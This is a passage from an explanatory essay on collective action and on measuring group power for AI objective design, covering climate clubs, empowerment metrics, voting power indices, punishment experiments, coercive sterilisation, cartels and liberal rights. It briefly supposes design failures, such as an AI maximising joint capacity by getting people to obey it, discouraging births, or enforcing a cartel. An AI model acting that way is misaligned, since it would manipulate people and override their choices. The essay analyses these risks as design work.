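In theory, a threat of permanent punishment, like Ana's against Ben, would keep any number of sufficiently patient countries cooperating. But after a defection, all ten would gain by forgiving it and starting again. Barrett argues in a later part of the FAO report that the threat is not credible, because everyone can foresee this. He concludes that, in general, a treaty with many members survives only if it requires little more than they would have done anyway. A small group of countries can achieve more. In *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, Barrett cites the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty,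 which succeeded with only four members.

The number three depends on the formula. Other formulas in the same report give stable agreements with anywhere from no members to every country, although the large ones still achieve little. In *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021) find that an agreement can start small and become large if its members cooperate only partially. They also find that deep agreements attract fewer countries than shallow ones but last longer.

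### What penalties add

In Barrett's model, countries can punish a defector only by reducing their own pollution less. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) tested a trade penalty instead. Club members agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus simulated 15 regions with four carbon prices and tariffs from 0 to 10%.

| Carbon price per tonne | No tariff | With a tariff |
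|---|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | Nobody joins | Every region joins at a tariff of roughly 2–3% or more |
| $50 | Nobody joins | The club achieves over 90% of the possible gain at 5% or more |
| $100 | Nobody joins | Few regions join except at the highest tariffs, and never all of them |

The club fails at a carbon price of $100 because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, while the cost of the tariff stays the same.

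The United States, for example, would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside the club if there were no tariff, assuming a carbon price of $25 and all other high-income countries as members. With a 4% tariff, it would be $44.1 billion better off inside. Much of that gain comes from tariffs on countries still outside, which nobody would pay once they had all joined. But even as the only outsider, the United States would lose about $10 billion a year to a 2% tariff, slightly more than it would save by staying out.

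Nordhaus also ran the simulation without a tariff, starting with the original members of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Their cooperation collapsed every time. This matches what happened to the treaty, although Nordhaus already knew the outcome when he built the model.

Nordhaus's result depends on outsiders not retaliating. If they taxed the club's exports in return, a small club would face tariffs from most of the world, so the penalty might work only after many countries had joined. Nordhaus would change trade law to prohibit retaliation, but the Niskanen Center's *Potential Challenges to a Climate Club* notes that amending the rule on equal treatment of trading partners requires a unanimous decision. Every country the tariff would target therefore has a veto. Nordhaus also warns that his club could damage the open trading system. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and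 the imperative of enforcement*, agrees that a climate treaty needs enforcement but doubts that strong trade restrictions would be credible or legitimate. He prefers separate, linked agreements on individual gases.

Later simulations support the idea but find smaller benefits. In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, a club achieves between 33% and 68% of the best possible reduction in emissions, depending on which countries start it. Carbon taxes at the border achieve only 3.4% if they aren't used as a threat. In Iverson (2024), a second tier of countries can set lower carbon prices, and the club achieves a third of the efficient reduction with only the United States and the European Union in the first tier.

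Penalties of this kind are harder to apply to arms. North always gains 2 units by arming, so a penalty of more than 2 would make restraint its better choice. If an armed state could seize everything its neighbour owned, the penalty would have to exceed 4 units, half of what North has. In Nordhaus's example, a 4% tariff costs the United States $15.6 billion a year, about a thousandth of its economy. A government may change its carbon price to avoid a loss of that size, but it won't give up weapons it believes it needs to survive.

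## Measuring what the group can do

A treaty between two armed states, a fishing quota and a contract to dig a channel can all look like losses to an AI that counts each party's options separately. To see the gain, a reviewer also needs to measure collective power, the range of outcomes a group can reliably bring about given how it actually makes decisions. Several existing metrics come close to measuring this.

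### Giving every subgroup its own power

Heitzig and Potham mention one alternative in a footnote but don't develop it. It would extend their measure of individual power to groups by listing the goals a group might have, working out how well its members could attain each one together, and basing the total on the power of every subgroup.

Suppose Ana and Ben are in the room with the heavy door that takes two people to open, and the room also has two ordinary exits. Each of them alone has two options, or 1 bit. As a pair they have five options, or 2.32 bits, because they can combine the ordinary exits in four ways or leave together through the heavy door. If somebody bricks up the heavy door, the pair's score falls to 2 bits, but neither individual score changes.

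This loss almost disappears if the pair is counted as a third person in Heitzig and Potham's current aggregate, P. With ξ = 1, bricking up the door lowers P by only 0.06 bits. The formula gives the most weight to whoever has the least power, and a group that can do everything its members can do separately will rarely have the least. A designer who wants collective power to matter must therefore weight or report it separately.

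### Treating everyone's actions as one channel

Joint empowerment is the information that all the members' actions together can carry into the result. Shah and colleagues gave each agent its own channel and treated the others as noise, whereas joint empowerment puts everyone's actions into a single channel. In *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (2012), Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv distinguish two versions of it. If A and B are the two agents' actions and R is the result, then:

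Total capacity = max of MI(A, B; R) when the agents choose independently

Joint capacity = max of MI(A, B; R) when they may coordinate

Their abstract examples correspond to four situations that Ana and Ben might face. The table gives the bits in each.

| What their actions determine | Each alone, if the other acts at random | Pair, choosing independently | Pair, coordinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fields, with one gate each | 1 | 2 | 2 |
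| One lamp with two switches | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The water level in a pond, set by how many of two gates are open | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.58 |
| Whether a shared field is wet or dry, with a coin toss if they disagree | 0.19 | 0.5 | 1 |

Adding up individual scores can give the wrong total, as the lamp shows. If Ben flips his switch at random, the lamp is equally likely to be on or off whatever Ana does, so she has 0 bits. Ben has 0 bits for the same reason, so the sum is 0 even though their two actions fully determine the lamp. The sum can also be too high. If the AI assumes that each knows what the other will do, each has 1 bit and the sum is 2 bits, but a lamp with two states allows at most 1. Yang and colleagues call a sum of this kind "joint empowerment", so a reviewer should check which quantity a paper means.

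Coordination helps most with the shared field. If Ana and Ben choose independently, they may disagree and leave the decision to the coin. If they coordinate, they can get whichever result they choose. This doubles their capacity, which is the largest gain that Capdepuy and colleagues found when sampling simple two-agent channels. The gain was much smaller in their simulations of two agents on a row of tiles, who could move left, move right or stay put, but could not share a tile. Coordination raised capacity from 2.5 bits to 2.58 when the agents stood side by side, and from 2.92 to 3 when there was one tile between them. It made no difference when they were further apart. These simulations lasted a single step, so they provide little evidence about how much coordination helps with a dam that takes weeks to build.

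Capdepuy and colleagues expected agents that maximise their own empowerment to coordinate spontaneously in some settings, since coordination can increase everyone's influence. Their earlier work provides some support for this. In it, they placed 1,000 agents on a grid, and each moved towards positions where its own empowerment was higher. The agents formed dense clusters, some surrounded by rings, but no structure lasted. They measured only individual empowerment, so the clusters are not evidence that the group could do more.

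Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that agents who each maximise their own empowerment do not automatically maximise joint empowerment. In one example, two agents take turns sending messages. If each replies predictably, both have a lot of control over what they hear next, so both can score highly on empowerment by exchanging arbitrary messages that achieve nothing. The argument is informal and rests partly on biology. Cells communicated long before complex organisms evolved, and complex organisms also needed ways for their cells to stick together, divide up functions and limit conflict.

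### The imaginary controller

Joint capacity measures what somebody could do who controlled every member's actions. A group of free people can usually do much less.

In the example of the silted channel, Ana and Ben can each dig or stay at home. That gives four combinations, so their joint capacity is 2 bits before they sign any contract. One of the four is that both dig, although we would expect neither to dig if they are self-interested. If they sign a contract that nobody can cancel, only one combination remains and joint capacity falls to 0. If they can cancel it together, a controller could make them cancel, so joint capacity stays at 2 bits. The contract never raises joint capacity, because the combination it is meant to make possible, in which both dig, is already counted. Adding joint capacity to the individual count would therefore give an AI no reason to support the contract.

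Capdepuy and colleagues also prove that coordinating through a common signal does not raise the agents' capacity once the calculation leaves out whatever the signal already determines. In the shared field, Ana and Ben can coordinate perfectly by both copying the signal, but then the signal controls whether the field is wet, and their own actions add nothing.

This is harmless if the signal is a plan the two of them made together, but if it is an instruction from the AI, the AI has the control. An AI that maximised joint capacity could therefore score well by getting everyone to obey it.

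### What each coalition can secure

Effectivity functions describe a group's power without assuming a controller for everyone. Researchers first studied them systematically in social choice theory, particularly to model voting, according to *Algebraic Properties of Stochastic Effectivity Functions* (2014). A coalition is any set of members who act together, and an effectivity function lists what each coalition can force. In the definition that *Beyond Ability* (2026) uses, coalition C can enforce a set of outcomes X if:

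C's members have a joint plan that puts the outcome in X, whatever everyone else does

A larger coalition can always enforce whatever a smaller coalition inside it can, since the extra members need not interfere. If an AI's calculations break this rule, they contain a mistake.

The list depends on the procedure, including who moves first. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) shows how to represent a procedure in which one person responds to another's move. If Ben sets his switch after seeing what Ana did, he can secure either state of the lamp and she can secure neither.

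Now suppose Ana, Ben and their neighbour Chloe vote on four alternatives: a dam, a well, a new channel or the status quo. A project goes ahead if enough of them vote for it, and otherwise nothing changes. The table shows how many of the four outcomes each coalition can secure.

| Who acts together | Unanimity | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| One voter | 1 | 0 |
| Two voters | 1 | 4 |
| All three voters | 4 | 4 |

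Under unanimity, one voter can secure the status quo by refusing to agree to anything else, and two voters can do no more. Under majority rule, any two voters can secure whichever outcome they like, but one voter alone can't secure any outcome, because the other two can always outvote her.

An AI that counted only what individuals can secure would favour unanimity, but it would favour majority rule if it counted what pairs can secure. Counting only what all three can secure together would not distinguish the rules, since the whole group can secure everything under either. The rules differ when not everybody agrees, so a reviewer has to look at coalitions of intermediate size.

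A guarantee is a strict standard, and a measure based on probabilities can rank the rules differently. When villagers voted on the dam by majority, each scored 0.17 bits on Heitzig and Potham's individual measure with three voters and −0.08 with five. Under unanimity, the scores would be 0.09 and 0.01. Individual scores are therefore higher under majority rule in the smaller group and under unanimity in the larger one, although unanimity is harder to reach in the larger group.

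### The power to act and the power to prevent

The sociologist James Coleman proposed a simpler number for the whole group. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, considered every possible combination of yes and no votes and counted each once. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, sets out the three resulting measures:

- The group's power to act is the share of all combinations in which the proposal passes.
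- A member's power to prevent action is the share of passing combinations that would fail if she switched to no.
- A member's power to initiate action is the share of failing combinations that would pass if she switched to yes.

Three voters can vote on a proposal in eight ways.

| | Unanimity | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| Group's power to act | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Each member's power to prevent action | 1 | 1/2 |
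| Each member's power to initiate action | 1/7 | 1/2 |

Under unanimity, the group's power to act halves with each additional member, so for ten people it is 1 in 1,024. Coleman found that the original rules of the United Nations Security Council had nearly immobilised it. The Council had 11 members, and a decision needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. Only 57 of the 2,048 possible combinations of votes, or 2.8%, could pass a decision. After the Council grew to 15 members and required nine votes, the figure fell to 2.6%.

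A member that insists on a veto can lose power to make changes. When the United States and Britain were designing the International Monetary Fund, the Americans wanted major decisions to require four fifths of the votes. They expected to hold about a third, enough to block any such decision. John Maynard Keynes objected that the rule would limit their power to make changes as much as it increased their power to stop them. Leech's calculations for the modern Fund support him. At the 85% majority required for special decisions, the United States has total power to prevent action, but its power to initiate action is close to zero, like every other member's.

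A high power to act can be harmful. If any one of ten farmers can pollute a stream, 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations of their choices lead to pollution, so the group's power to act is very high by this measure. Cleaning up the stream would probably require a majority. A reviewer should therefore calculate the group's power to restrain its members as well as its power to go ahead.

### Using the behaviour that the AI predicts

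A measure that counts every combination of votes once describes people's rights, not how they are likely to vote. Leech notes that changing how the combinations are counted turns a measure of formal power into a measure of actual power. Coleman also treats formal power only as an input to predicting behaviour.

*Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) offers a more realistic starting point, which is what a coalition can choose given how others are behaving. Suppose the AI predicts that Ben will vote for the dam and Chloe for the status quo. Under majority rule, Ana's vote would then decide the result, though she can't guarantee either outcome because Ben and Chloe might vote differently. Predictions can also reduce a coalition's power. If Ana and Ben have not spoken for years, the four outcomes they could secure together are available only in theory.

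A reviewer can combine this approach with Heitzig and Potham's footnote. For each goal the group might have, the AI estimates how likely the group is to achieve it if its members want it, given their rules, habits and opportunities to make agreements. The formula for individual power then converts these probabilities into bits.

Suppose that without enforceable contracts, Ana and Ben clear the silted channel only 10% of the time when both want it clear, because each hopes the other will dig. They can always leave it silted. With ζ = 2, the pair's power is log₂(0.1² + 1²), or 0.01 bits. If enforceable contracts raise the first probability to 95%, the pair's power rises to log₂(0.95² + 1²), or 0.93 bits. It stays there after they sign, provided they can still cancel the contract together. The reviewer can now see that each household loses 1 bit of choice for the day, while the pair gains 0.91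 bits.

The probabilities here are invented, and an AI's estimates could also be wrong. If the AI put the chance of the neighbours digging without a contract at 95%, it would calculate no benefit from the contract. Its estimates therefore need checking against what this group, or similar groups, have managed before.

### Which groups to count

Heitzig and Potham's alternative would calculate power for every subgroup, and the number of subgroups roughly doubles with each additional person. Three people form 7 subgroups, including each person alone. Ten people form 1,023, and a water association with fifty members has about 1.1 quadrillion.

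The AI could count only groups that already have a way of making decisions, such as the association and its committees. That would make the calculation manageable, but it would give no weight to members who have not yet organised, including those who might want to replace the committee. Counting every pair would add 1,225 groups, most of which will never do anything together. Some groups exist to take things from others. If the upstream farmers count as a group, their ability to agree to keep all the water raises the score. Somebody has to decide which groups and goals count, and the people affected may reasonably disagree.

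A group's score also may not show that some members have no power. Suppose five villagers decide by majority vote, and each is equally likely to vote either way. Any one villager casts the deciding vote with probability 3/8. Now three of them agree to settle each question among themselves by majority and then vote together. Leech describes how Coleman calculated the effect of joining such a bloc by multiplying a member's power inside the bloc by the bloc's power in the full vote. Each of the three has a power of 1/2 inside the bloc, and the bloc always wins, so each member's power rises from 3/8 to 1/2. The other two villagers can no longer affect any decision.

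The village's power to act is 1/2 both before and after the three make their agreement, so a reviewer has to list each member's power next to the group's to notice what happened to the other two.

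## When the individual should be protected from the group

If three of the five villagers who share a channel vote as a bloc, they can send every repair crew to their own end, and the other two cannot stop them. The bloc could also fine the other two for things its own members do. An AI that helped this village act collectively would be helping three people govern five, so anyone who wants the AI to stop protecting individual options has to explain what would protect the other two.

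### Punishing people who contribute

Most of the evidence that sanctions raise contributions comes from the United States and Western Europe. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities around the world. As in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, players in groups of four could each contribute up to 20 tokens a round to a common project, for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the rounds with punishment, a player could pay 1 token to take 3 from another group member. Nobody learned who had punished them.

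Players in every city punished people who had contributed less than they had. Some also punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. This was rare in Boston, but in some other cities players punished these people as harshly as they punished free-riders.

| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
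|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The more antisocial punishment a city had, the less its players contributed when punishment was possible (rank correlation −0.90). In five of the 16 cities, the power to punish did not significantly change contributions. Across individual groups, an extra point of average antisocial punishment was associated with about 2.2 fewer tokens contributed, while an extra point of punishment for free-riders was associated with only 0.5 more.

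Revenge explains part of this. In most cities, players who lost tokens to punishment punished more cooperators in the next round. They could not know who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely to have done it. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* reports that the economist Herbert Gintis linked low antisocial punishment to democracy, but notes that China does not fit the pattern.

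These players were strangers who punished individually and had not agreed on any rule, so the results may exaggerate what an organised group would do. Even so, the results are a problem for any simple policy on sanctions. An AI that blocked all punishment would have reduced contributions by almost half in the Boston groups and not at all in the Athens groups. An AI that supported all punishment would have helped people take revenge on the most generous players. A better policy is to check whether the person facing punishment has broken a rule that the group announced beforehand.

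### Hardin on having children

Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* is mainly an argument about population. He called the freedom to breed "intolerable" and wanted to restrict it, much as society restricts the freedom of would-be bank robbers without regret. In a welfare state, other people help to feed and educate the children of large families. Parents therefore bear only part of the expense of another child, just as a herdsman bears only part of the damage from grazing another animal on shared pasture. Hardin expected appeals to conscience to fail, because people who ignored them would have more children than people who listened.

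The comparison with the pasture is weak. An extra cow only eats grass, but a child grows up to work, pay taxes and have options of their own, so the net effect on everyone else could be positive or negative. Hardin's forecast was also wrong. The world's fertility rate has fallen from nearly five children per woman in 1968 to fewer than 2.5, and most countries lowered theirs without compulsion. Many governments now pay people to have more children.

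India tried compulsory sterilisation during the Emergency of 1975–77, when Indira Gandhi's government suspended civil liberties. Singh and Vincent (2026) describe the campaign in *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence*. Officials had to meet sterilisation targets, and state governments could withhold pay and promotion from teachers and other employees until they had the operation or filled a quota. People needed a sterilisation certificate to get housing, irrigation, ration cards or public health care. Doctors sterilised 8.3 million people in 1976–77, including 6.2 million by vasectomy, which could not be reversed at the time. They had performed 1.5 million vasectomies the year before.

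Singh and Vincent find no evidence that the campaign reduced fertility, but they find that murders rose by about 17% and reported rapes by about 33% in districts with more coercion, relative to other districts. These differences lasted for decades. The government did not choose districts at random, and the figure for rapes may partly reflect changes in reporting. The figure for murders is more reliable because murders are less likely to go unreported. According to Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations*, the campaign fell disproportionately on poor people and those outside the elite castes.

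Hardin could reply that he had asked for coercion "mutually agreed upon", and that Indians had not agreed to be coerced. They voted the government out in March 1977, at their first opportunity. But this reply depends heavily on those three words, because the argument about the pasture gives a government a reason to coerce people whether or not they have agreed.

An AI could reach Hardin's conclusion on its own and discourage births, because the aggregate P that Heitzig and Potham propose falls with each additional person.

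### Cartels

Sometimes a group benefits its own members but harms everyone else. Suppose again that a hundred farmers want water, with the most each would pay spread evenly from 0 to 100 points, and that two firms can supply it at no cost. Competition drives the price close to 0, and the farmers together gain about 5,000 points. If the firms agree to charge 50, as a single owner would, they share 2,500 points and the farmers gain only 1,250. The other 1,250 are lost because the farmers who would pay less than 50 go without water.

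The cartel solves a collective action problem for the firms. Each firm is tempted to charge 49 and take nearly all of the 2,500 for itself, so they need promises, monitoring and penalties, as the villagers with the channel do. An AI that measured only the firms' collective power would count the cartel as a success and might help enforce it.

Competition law deliberately protects companies that defect from a price-fixing agreement, so that the agreement will fail. In the European Union, such agreements are void, so no court will enforce them. Many authorities also let the first member who confesses escape a fine. In the 1990s an executive at the American company Archer Daniels Midland secretly recorded meetings of a cartel in lysine, an animal feed additive, for the FBI. The company pleaded guilty in 1996 and paid a $100 million fine for fixing the prices of lysine and citric acid.

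A cartel can look like conservation because both involve an agreement to produce less. If the four fishers on the lake agree on a quota of 1 tonne each instead of 2, the fish stock will be no larger next year, but the price of fish may rise. A reviewer can detect this by checking whether a looser rule would protect the resource equally well.

### Paying for benefits you did not ask for

Free-riding seems unfair even when it harms nobody in particular. In *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that when people restrict their freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. By this principle of fairness, Ben owes Ana a day's digging if he waters his field from the channel she cleared.

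Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that benefiting from a group's scheme does not by itself oblige a person to contribute to it. In his example, your 364 neighbours set up a public address system and assign each adult, including you, one day a year to play records and tell stories. You have sometimes opened your window and enjoyed it. Nozick denies that you must give up a day when your turn comes, since you never agreed to the scheme and might prefer the free day to a year of entertainment. If receiving a benefit were enough to create an obligation, anyone could place you under one by giving you things.

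He adds that the principle should at least require a person's benefit to exceed what he loses by doing his share. A household loses 3 points by digging the channel, and Ben gains 4 from the water if both households dig. If he kept bees and gained only 1, making him dig would leave him 2 points worse off than if nobody had cleared the channel.

John Rawls's version of the principle partly meets the objection, because it applies only to people who voluntarily accept the benefits of a fair scheme. Ben accepts the water by opening his gate and can refuse it by leaving the gate shut. He could not refuse the protection of a flood wall, so we could not tell from his use of it whether he had agreed to pay. An association therefore has a stronger claim to dues for water than for a wall, unless it can show that nearly everyone needs the wall. Nozick would still insist on actual consent, but few shared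 goods that people cannot refuse would continue to exist under that requirement.

### Harm to others

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use power over a person against his will only "to prevent harm to others", and that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. Mill was as worried about the pressure of public opinion as about the law, so the principle also applies to a village that shuns people for living oddly.

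The principle protects free-riders less than it seems to. Mill thought society could compel a person to do his fair share of the common defence, or of other joint work that society needs. He thought punishment for failing to help should be rarer than punishment for doing harm, but he did not rule it out. Whether an act counts as doing harm or failing to help depends on the baseline, as it did when Ben stayed at home on digging day.

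Mill does not offer a firm defence against Hardin either. He thought a state could legitimately forbid people to marry unless they could show they had the means to support a family, because too many children could hurt other workers by lowering wages. Almost anything a person does affects somebody else, so an AI whose only test was harm to others would find a reason to permit most restrictions.

### Sen's paradox

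In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) proved that protecting even a few private choices can conflict with letting the group do whatever all its members want. A group therefore cannot always compromise by following both rules.

Amartya Sen's example concerns one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, now usually called Prude and Lewd. Prude would like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would rather make Prude read it.

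| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prude** | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| **Lewd** | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

Suppose each of them has the right to decide whether he reads the book himself. Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so "nobody reads" must rank above "Prude reads". Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so "Lewd reads" must rank above "nobody reads". But both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so if society respects unanimous preferences, "Prude reads" must rank above "Lewd reads". The ranking is circular, so whichever outcome society chooses, one of these rules ranks a different outcome above it.

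Sen proved that no method of ranking outcomes can work for every possible combination of preferences while always respecting unanimous preferences and giving at least two people the final say over one private matter each.

An AI that protected both choices without knowing either person's preferences would let Prude refuse and Lewd read. Both would be worse off by their own standards than if Prude had read the book, as in the silted channel example. But Ana wants Ben to dig because she needs the water, while Lewd only has views about what Prude should read. Sen concluded that someone with liberal values may have to stop always following unanimous preferences. The example therefore gives an AI some reason to resist a restriction whose only benefit is that other people approve of it.

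Prude and Lewd could try to escape the problem through a contract in which Prude promises to read the book and Lewd promises not to. Enforcing it would intrude on Prude's private life, because somebody would have to check that he was really reading.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied to Sen in 1974 by letting people waive their rights. If Prude refuses to read the book, Lewd will use his right and read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. Prude therefore does better to waive his right and read it himself. This removes the circle, and both prefer this outcome to Lewd reading the book.

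But Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, shows that Gibbard's solution rewards bluffing. In an example from Gibbard, Angelina wants to marry Edwin, but would rather stay single than marry the judge. Edwin wants to stay single, but would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. If both are honest, they stay single. If Angelina pretends that she would rather marry the judge than stay single, Edwin waives his right to stay single and marries her. He could bluff in return by pretending not to mind her marrying the judge, but then she might end up marrying the judge, which neither of them wants.

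If an AI waived Edwin's protection on his behalf because of what Angelina announced, it would reward such threats. It is safer for the AI to tell Edwin that she may be bluffing and let him decide.

### Which rights, and how many bits

All these arguments assume that someone has already decided which choices are private. Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003), in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights*, compare choosing a shirt with smoking in a shared room. Hardly anyone disputes a person's right to choose between a blue shirt and a red one. In the shared room, society has to choose between the smoker's right to smoke and the non-smoker's right to clean air. Counting options cannot settle this, because whoever gets the right has 1 bit of control over the air and the other has none, so P is the same either way if the two are otherwise equal.

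Heitzig and Potham appeal to minimal individual rights to defend their strong protection of the least powerful, though they acknowledge that some of their axioms may seem extreme. Under one of these, limited trade-off, some losses to one person are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset. Under another, adding a person with unlimited power leaves the total unchanged. Together with the other axioms, these two prevent a group from justifying the ruin of one member by pointing to ever larger gains for another.

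This is a good argument for protecting people who have almost no options, but the formula protects how many options a person has, whereas Sen's rights concern particular choices. With ξ = 2, reducing someone from 10 bits to 9 adds about 1/260,000 as much to the sum behind P as reducing someone from 1 bit to 0. If the lost bit is the choice of whether to have children, the formula gives its loss almost no weight for anyone with plenty of other options. A designer who wants the AI to protect that choice has to specify it explicitly.

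### Six questions about a restriction

A reviewer can turn these arguments into questions about a specific rule or penalty.

1. **Did the people it binds have a say?** Individual consent is the strongest answer, and a vote in which everyone could take part is weaker. The reviewer should also check past votes, because a minority that loses every time has little say even if it always votes.

2. **Does it apply equally?** The wording may be neutral when the enforcement is not. A reviewer can compare penalties across rich and poor members, or the leaders' friends and their critics, and count how many fell on people who had kept the rule. The experiments with antisocial punishment suggest that this number may not be small.

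3. **Is the loss temporary and proportionate?** If Ben gains 1 point by staying at home and the association catches him half the time, any penalty above 2 points is enough to deter him. A penalty of 20 would need some other justification.

4. **Can the person appeal?** Somebody other than the accuser should hear the appeal, and before the penalty starts if nobody can undo it. A deadline prevents a defector from using appeals to outlast the penalty.

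5. **Does it leave a floor of options?** The group should say which options the floor contains. Drinking water, medical care, control over one's own body, and the freedom to criticise the rule are strong candidates. Being able to leave the group also belongs there, if there is anywhere to go.

6. **Who outside the group pays?** The reviewer should estimate the effect on buyers, neighbours and people not yet born, who usually had no vote.

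A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. For example, all the members of a cartel may have consented to it, but their consent does not help their customers.

The table applies the questions to an invented penalty in a water association and to India's sterilisation campaign.

| | Penalty for missing digging day | Sterilisation campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Say | All fifty members could vote on the rule | The government ruled by emergency powers and jailed opponents |
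| Equality | The chairman pays the same penalty as anyone else | Poor people and lower castes bore most of it |
| Duration and proportion | Two extra days of digging, or a closed gate for two weeks if he refuses | Permanent, with no evidence of lower fertility |
| Appeal | Three people from the next village decide within a week | The government had suspended the right to enforce basic liberties in court |
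| Floor | He keeps his household water and may sell up and leave | People without a certificate could lose rations and health care |
| Outsiders | Farms downstream get as much water as before | Later generations may have suffered more violence |

An AI should not shield a member from the first, even though he loses options. It should not help with the second at all, even if an official assures it that the whole country will benefit.

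### A harder case: compulsory union fees

Mark Janus worked for the state of Illinois. Most of his colleagues had chosen a union, which by law negotiated for all of them. He declined to join because he disagreed with its positions, but he still had to pay it about $45 a month, or 78% of full dues. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that such fees violate public employees' freedom of speech.

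The answers to most of the six questions support the fee. It was modest, it applied to every non-member in the same position, and it ended if he left the job. Non-members could challenge the union's calculation before an independent decision-maker. But his say was limited, because he could vote in the union only if he joined it. Taxpayers outside the group might have had to pay for higher wages, though they also elected the government that negotiated those wages.

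The disagreement is mainly about the minimum protection each individual is owed. The majority in Janus v. AFSCME held that nobody should have to fund speech he opposes, and that bargaining with a government over public money is political speech. Janus argued that he was not a free-rider but more like someone "shanghaied for an unwanted voyage", which is close to Nozick's objection. Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that even workers who liked the union would stop paying once they could get its benefits for free, and that the rest would then feel like suckers and stop paying too.

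Counting options cannot settle whether a $45 fee is an ordinary price or a violation of conscience. An AI should leave that question to courts and voters. Before 2018 it could have helped Janus challenge the fee openly, but it would have had no good reason to help him evade payment while he waited for a ruling.

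## Choosing a design that leaves groups able to act

An AI needs more than a count of each person's options if it is to leave union fees to the courts and not shield a villager who skips digging day from the penalty. A designer can make the AI look further ahead, count more people's options, or count the options of groups too. The designer can also redefine what counts as a loss, or restrict what the AI may do when a penalty is due. Each of these changes fixes a different failure, but most of them also cause a new one.

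### Looking further ahead

The smallest change is to keep the individual count but give the AI a longer horizon and a model of how people respond to its actions. This is enough for some problems. On the four fishers' lake, for example, an AI that counts everyone and looks three seasons ahead supports the quota. Such an AI can also accept a harsh penalty if it predicts that the penalty will make people follow the rule.

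When a group of ten excluded a member who had 2 bits, it took three better seasons to make up for the loss. If the AI thinks there is only an even chance that exclusion will bring better seasons, it takes six, and at one chance in ten it takes thirty. An AI with a ten-season horizon could therefore support or block the same penalty, depending on a probability that probably nobody has measured.

Heitzig and Potham worry that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, particularly of human behaviour. For example, an AI that wrongly assumes members will dig even without a penalty will see no benefit in having one. They also point out that a prediction can change what it predicts. If the AI announces that few people will come on digging day, some who had planned to come may stay at home.

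A longer horizon also does little for Ben's assistant in a large group, because the assistant counts only his share of the damage.

### Adding up everyone's options

A designer can repair this by adding other people's scores to Ben's:

Score = user's empowerment + λ × everyone else's empowerment

The weight λ determines how much the assistant counts effects on other people. In the association of fifty, Ben gained 0.1 bits by skipping his dues, while the other members lost 0.147 bits in total. The assistant advises him to pay if λ = 1, but helps him avoid paying if λ is below about 0.68.

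Yang and colleagues tested this objective with λ = 1 and one bystander. An assistant serving only the user had reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of 110 layouts. Under this objective, the bystander gained empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts. The gain was fairly large (an effect size of 0.78 standard deviations).

Across all 106 layouts, the bystander earned significantly more reward for reaching goals and the user earned significantly less. But the user may still have been better off than with no help. In the one layout that Yang and colleagues show in detail, both people did much better than with an assistant that acted at random.

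They call the result preliminary and see no objective way to choose the weights. The method also requires knowing what actions each bystander can take, which is unrealistic on a busy street. Their test had no goal that required two people, but they cite earlier work by van der Heiden and colleagues in which the same objective improved coordination on cooperative tasks.

The disadvantage to the user also matters commercially. Ana would like Ben's assistant to take her interests into account, but she does better if her own assistant serves only hers. If everyone chooses an assistant this way, the choice becomes a collective action problem, and a company that sells only the fairer kind, which also takes other people's interests into account, may lose its customers.

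In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham outline a compromise in which the AI assists its user only with actions that keep everyone's long-term power at least as high as it would be if today's level lasted for ever. This would stop Ben's assistant from emptying a well-managed lake. But if the lake is full and has no quota, each fisher has 2 bits of power today. A quota would give them 1.58 bits a season, and free access would leave them with nothing after two seasons, so the rule allows neither. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that constraints of this kind may be impossible to satisfy. A designer would then need a fallback, such as choosing the option that falls short by the least, which here is the quota.

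### Adding a term for collective power

A sum of individual scores can still leave out what two people can only do together, such as opening a door that is too heavy for either of them alone. A term for collective power includes this ability, but its weight is hard to choose.

On the day Ana and Ben's contract takes effect, they lose 2 bits of individual choice between them, and the pair gains 0.91 bits. Counting only that day, the AI supports the contract if it gives the pair's gain a weight of at least 2.2. At that weight, it would also let the pair gain 0.91 bits by taking 1 bit from each of two neighbours who had not signed anything. A designer who raises the weight to permit useful contracts may therefore also permit cartels.

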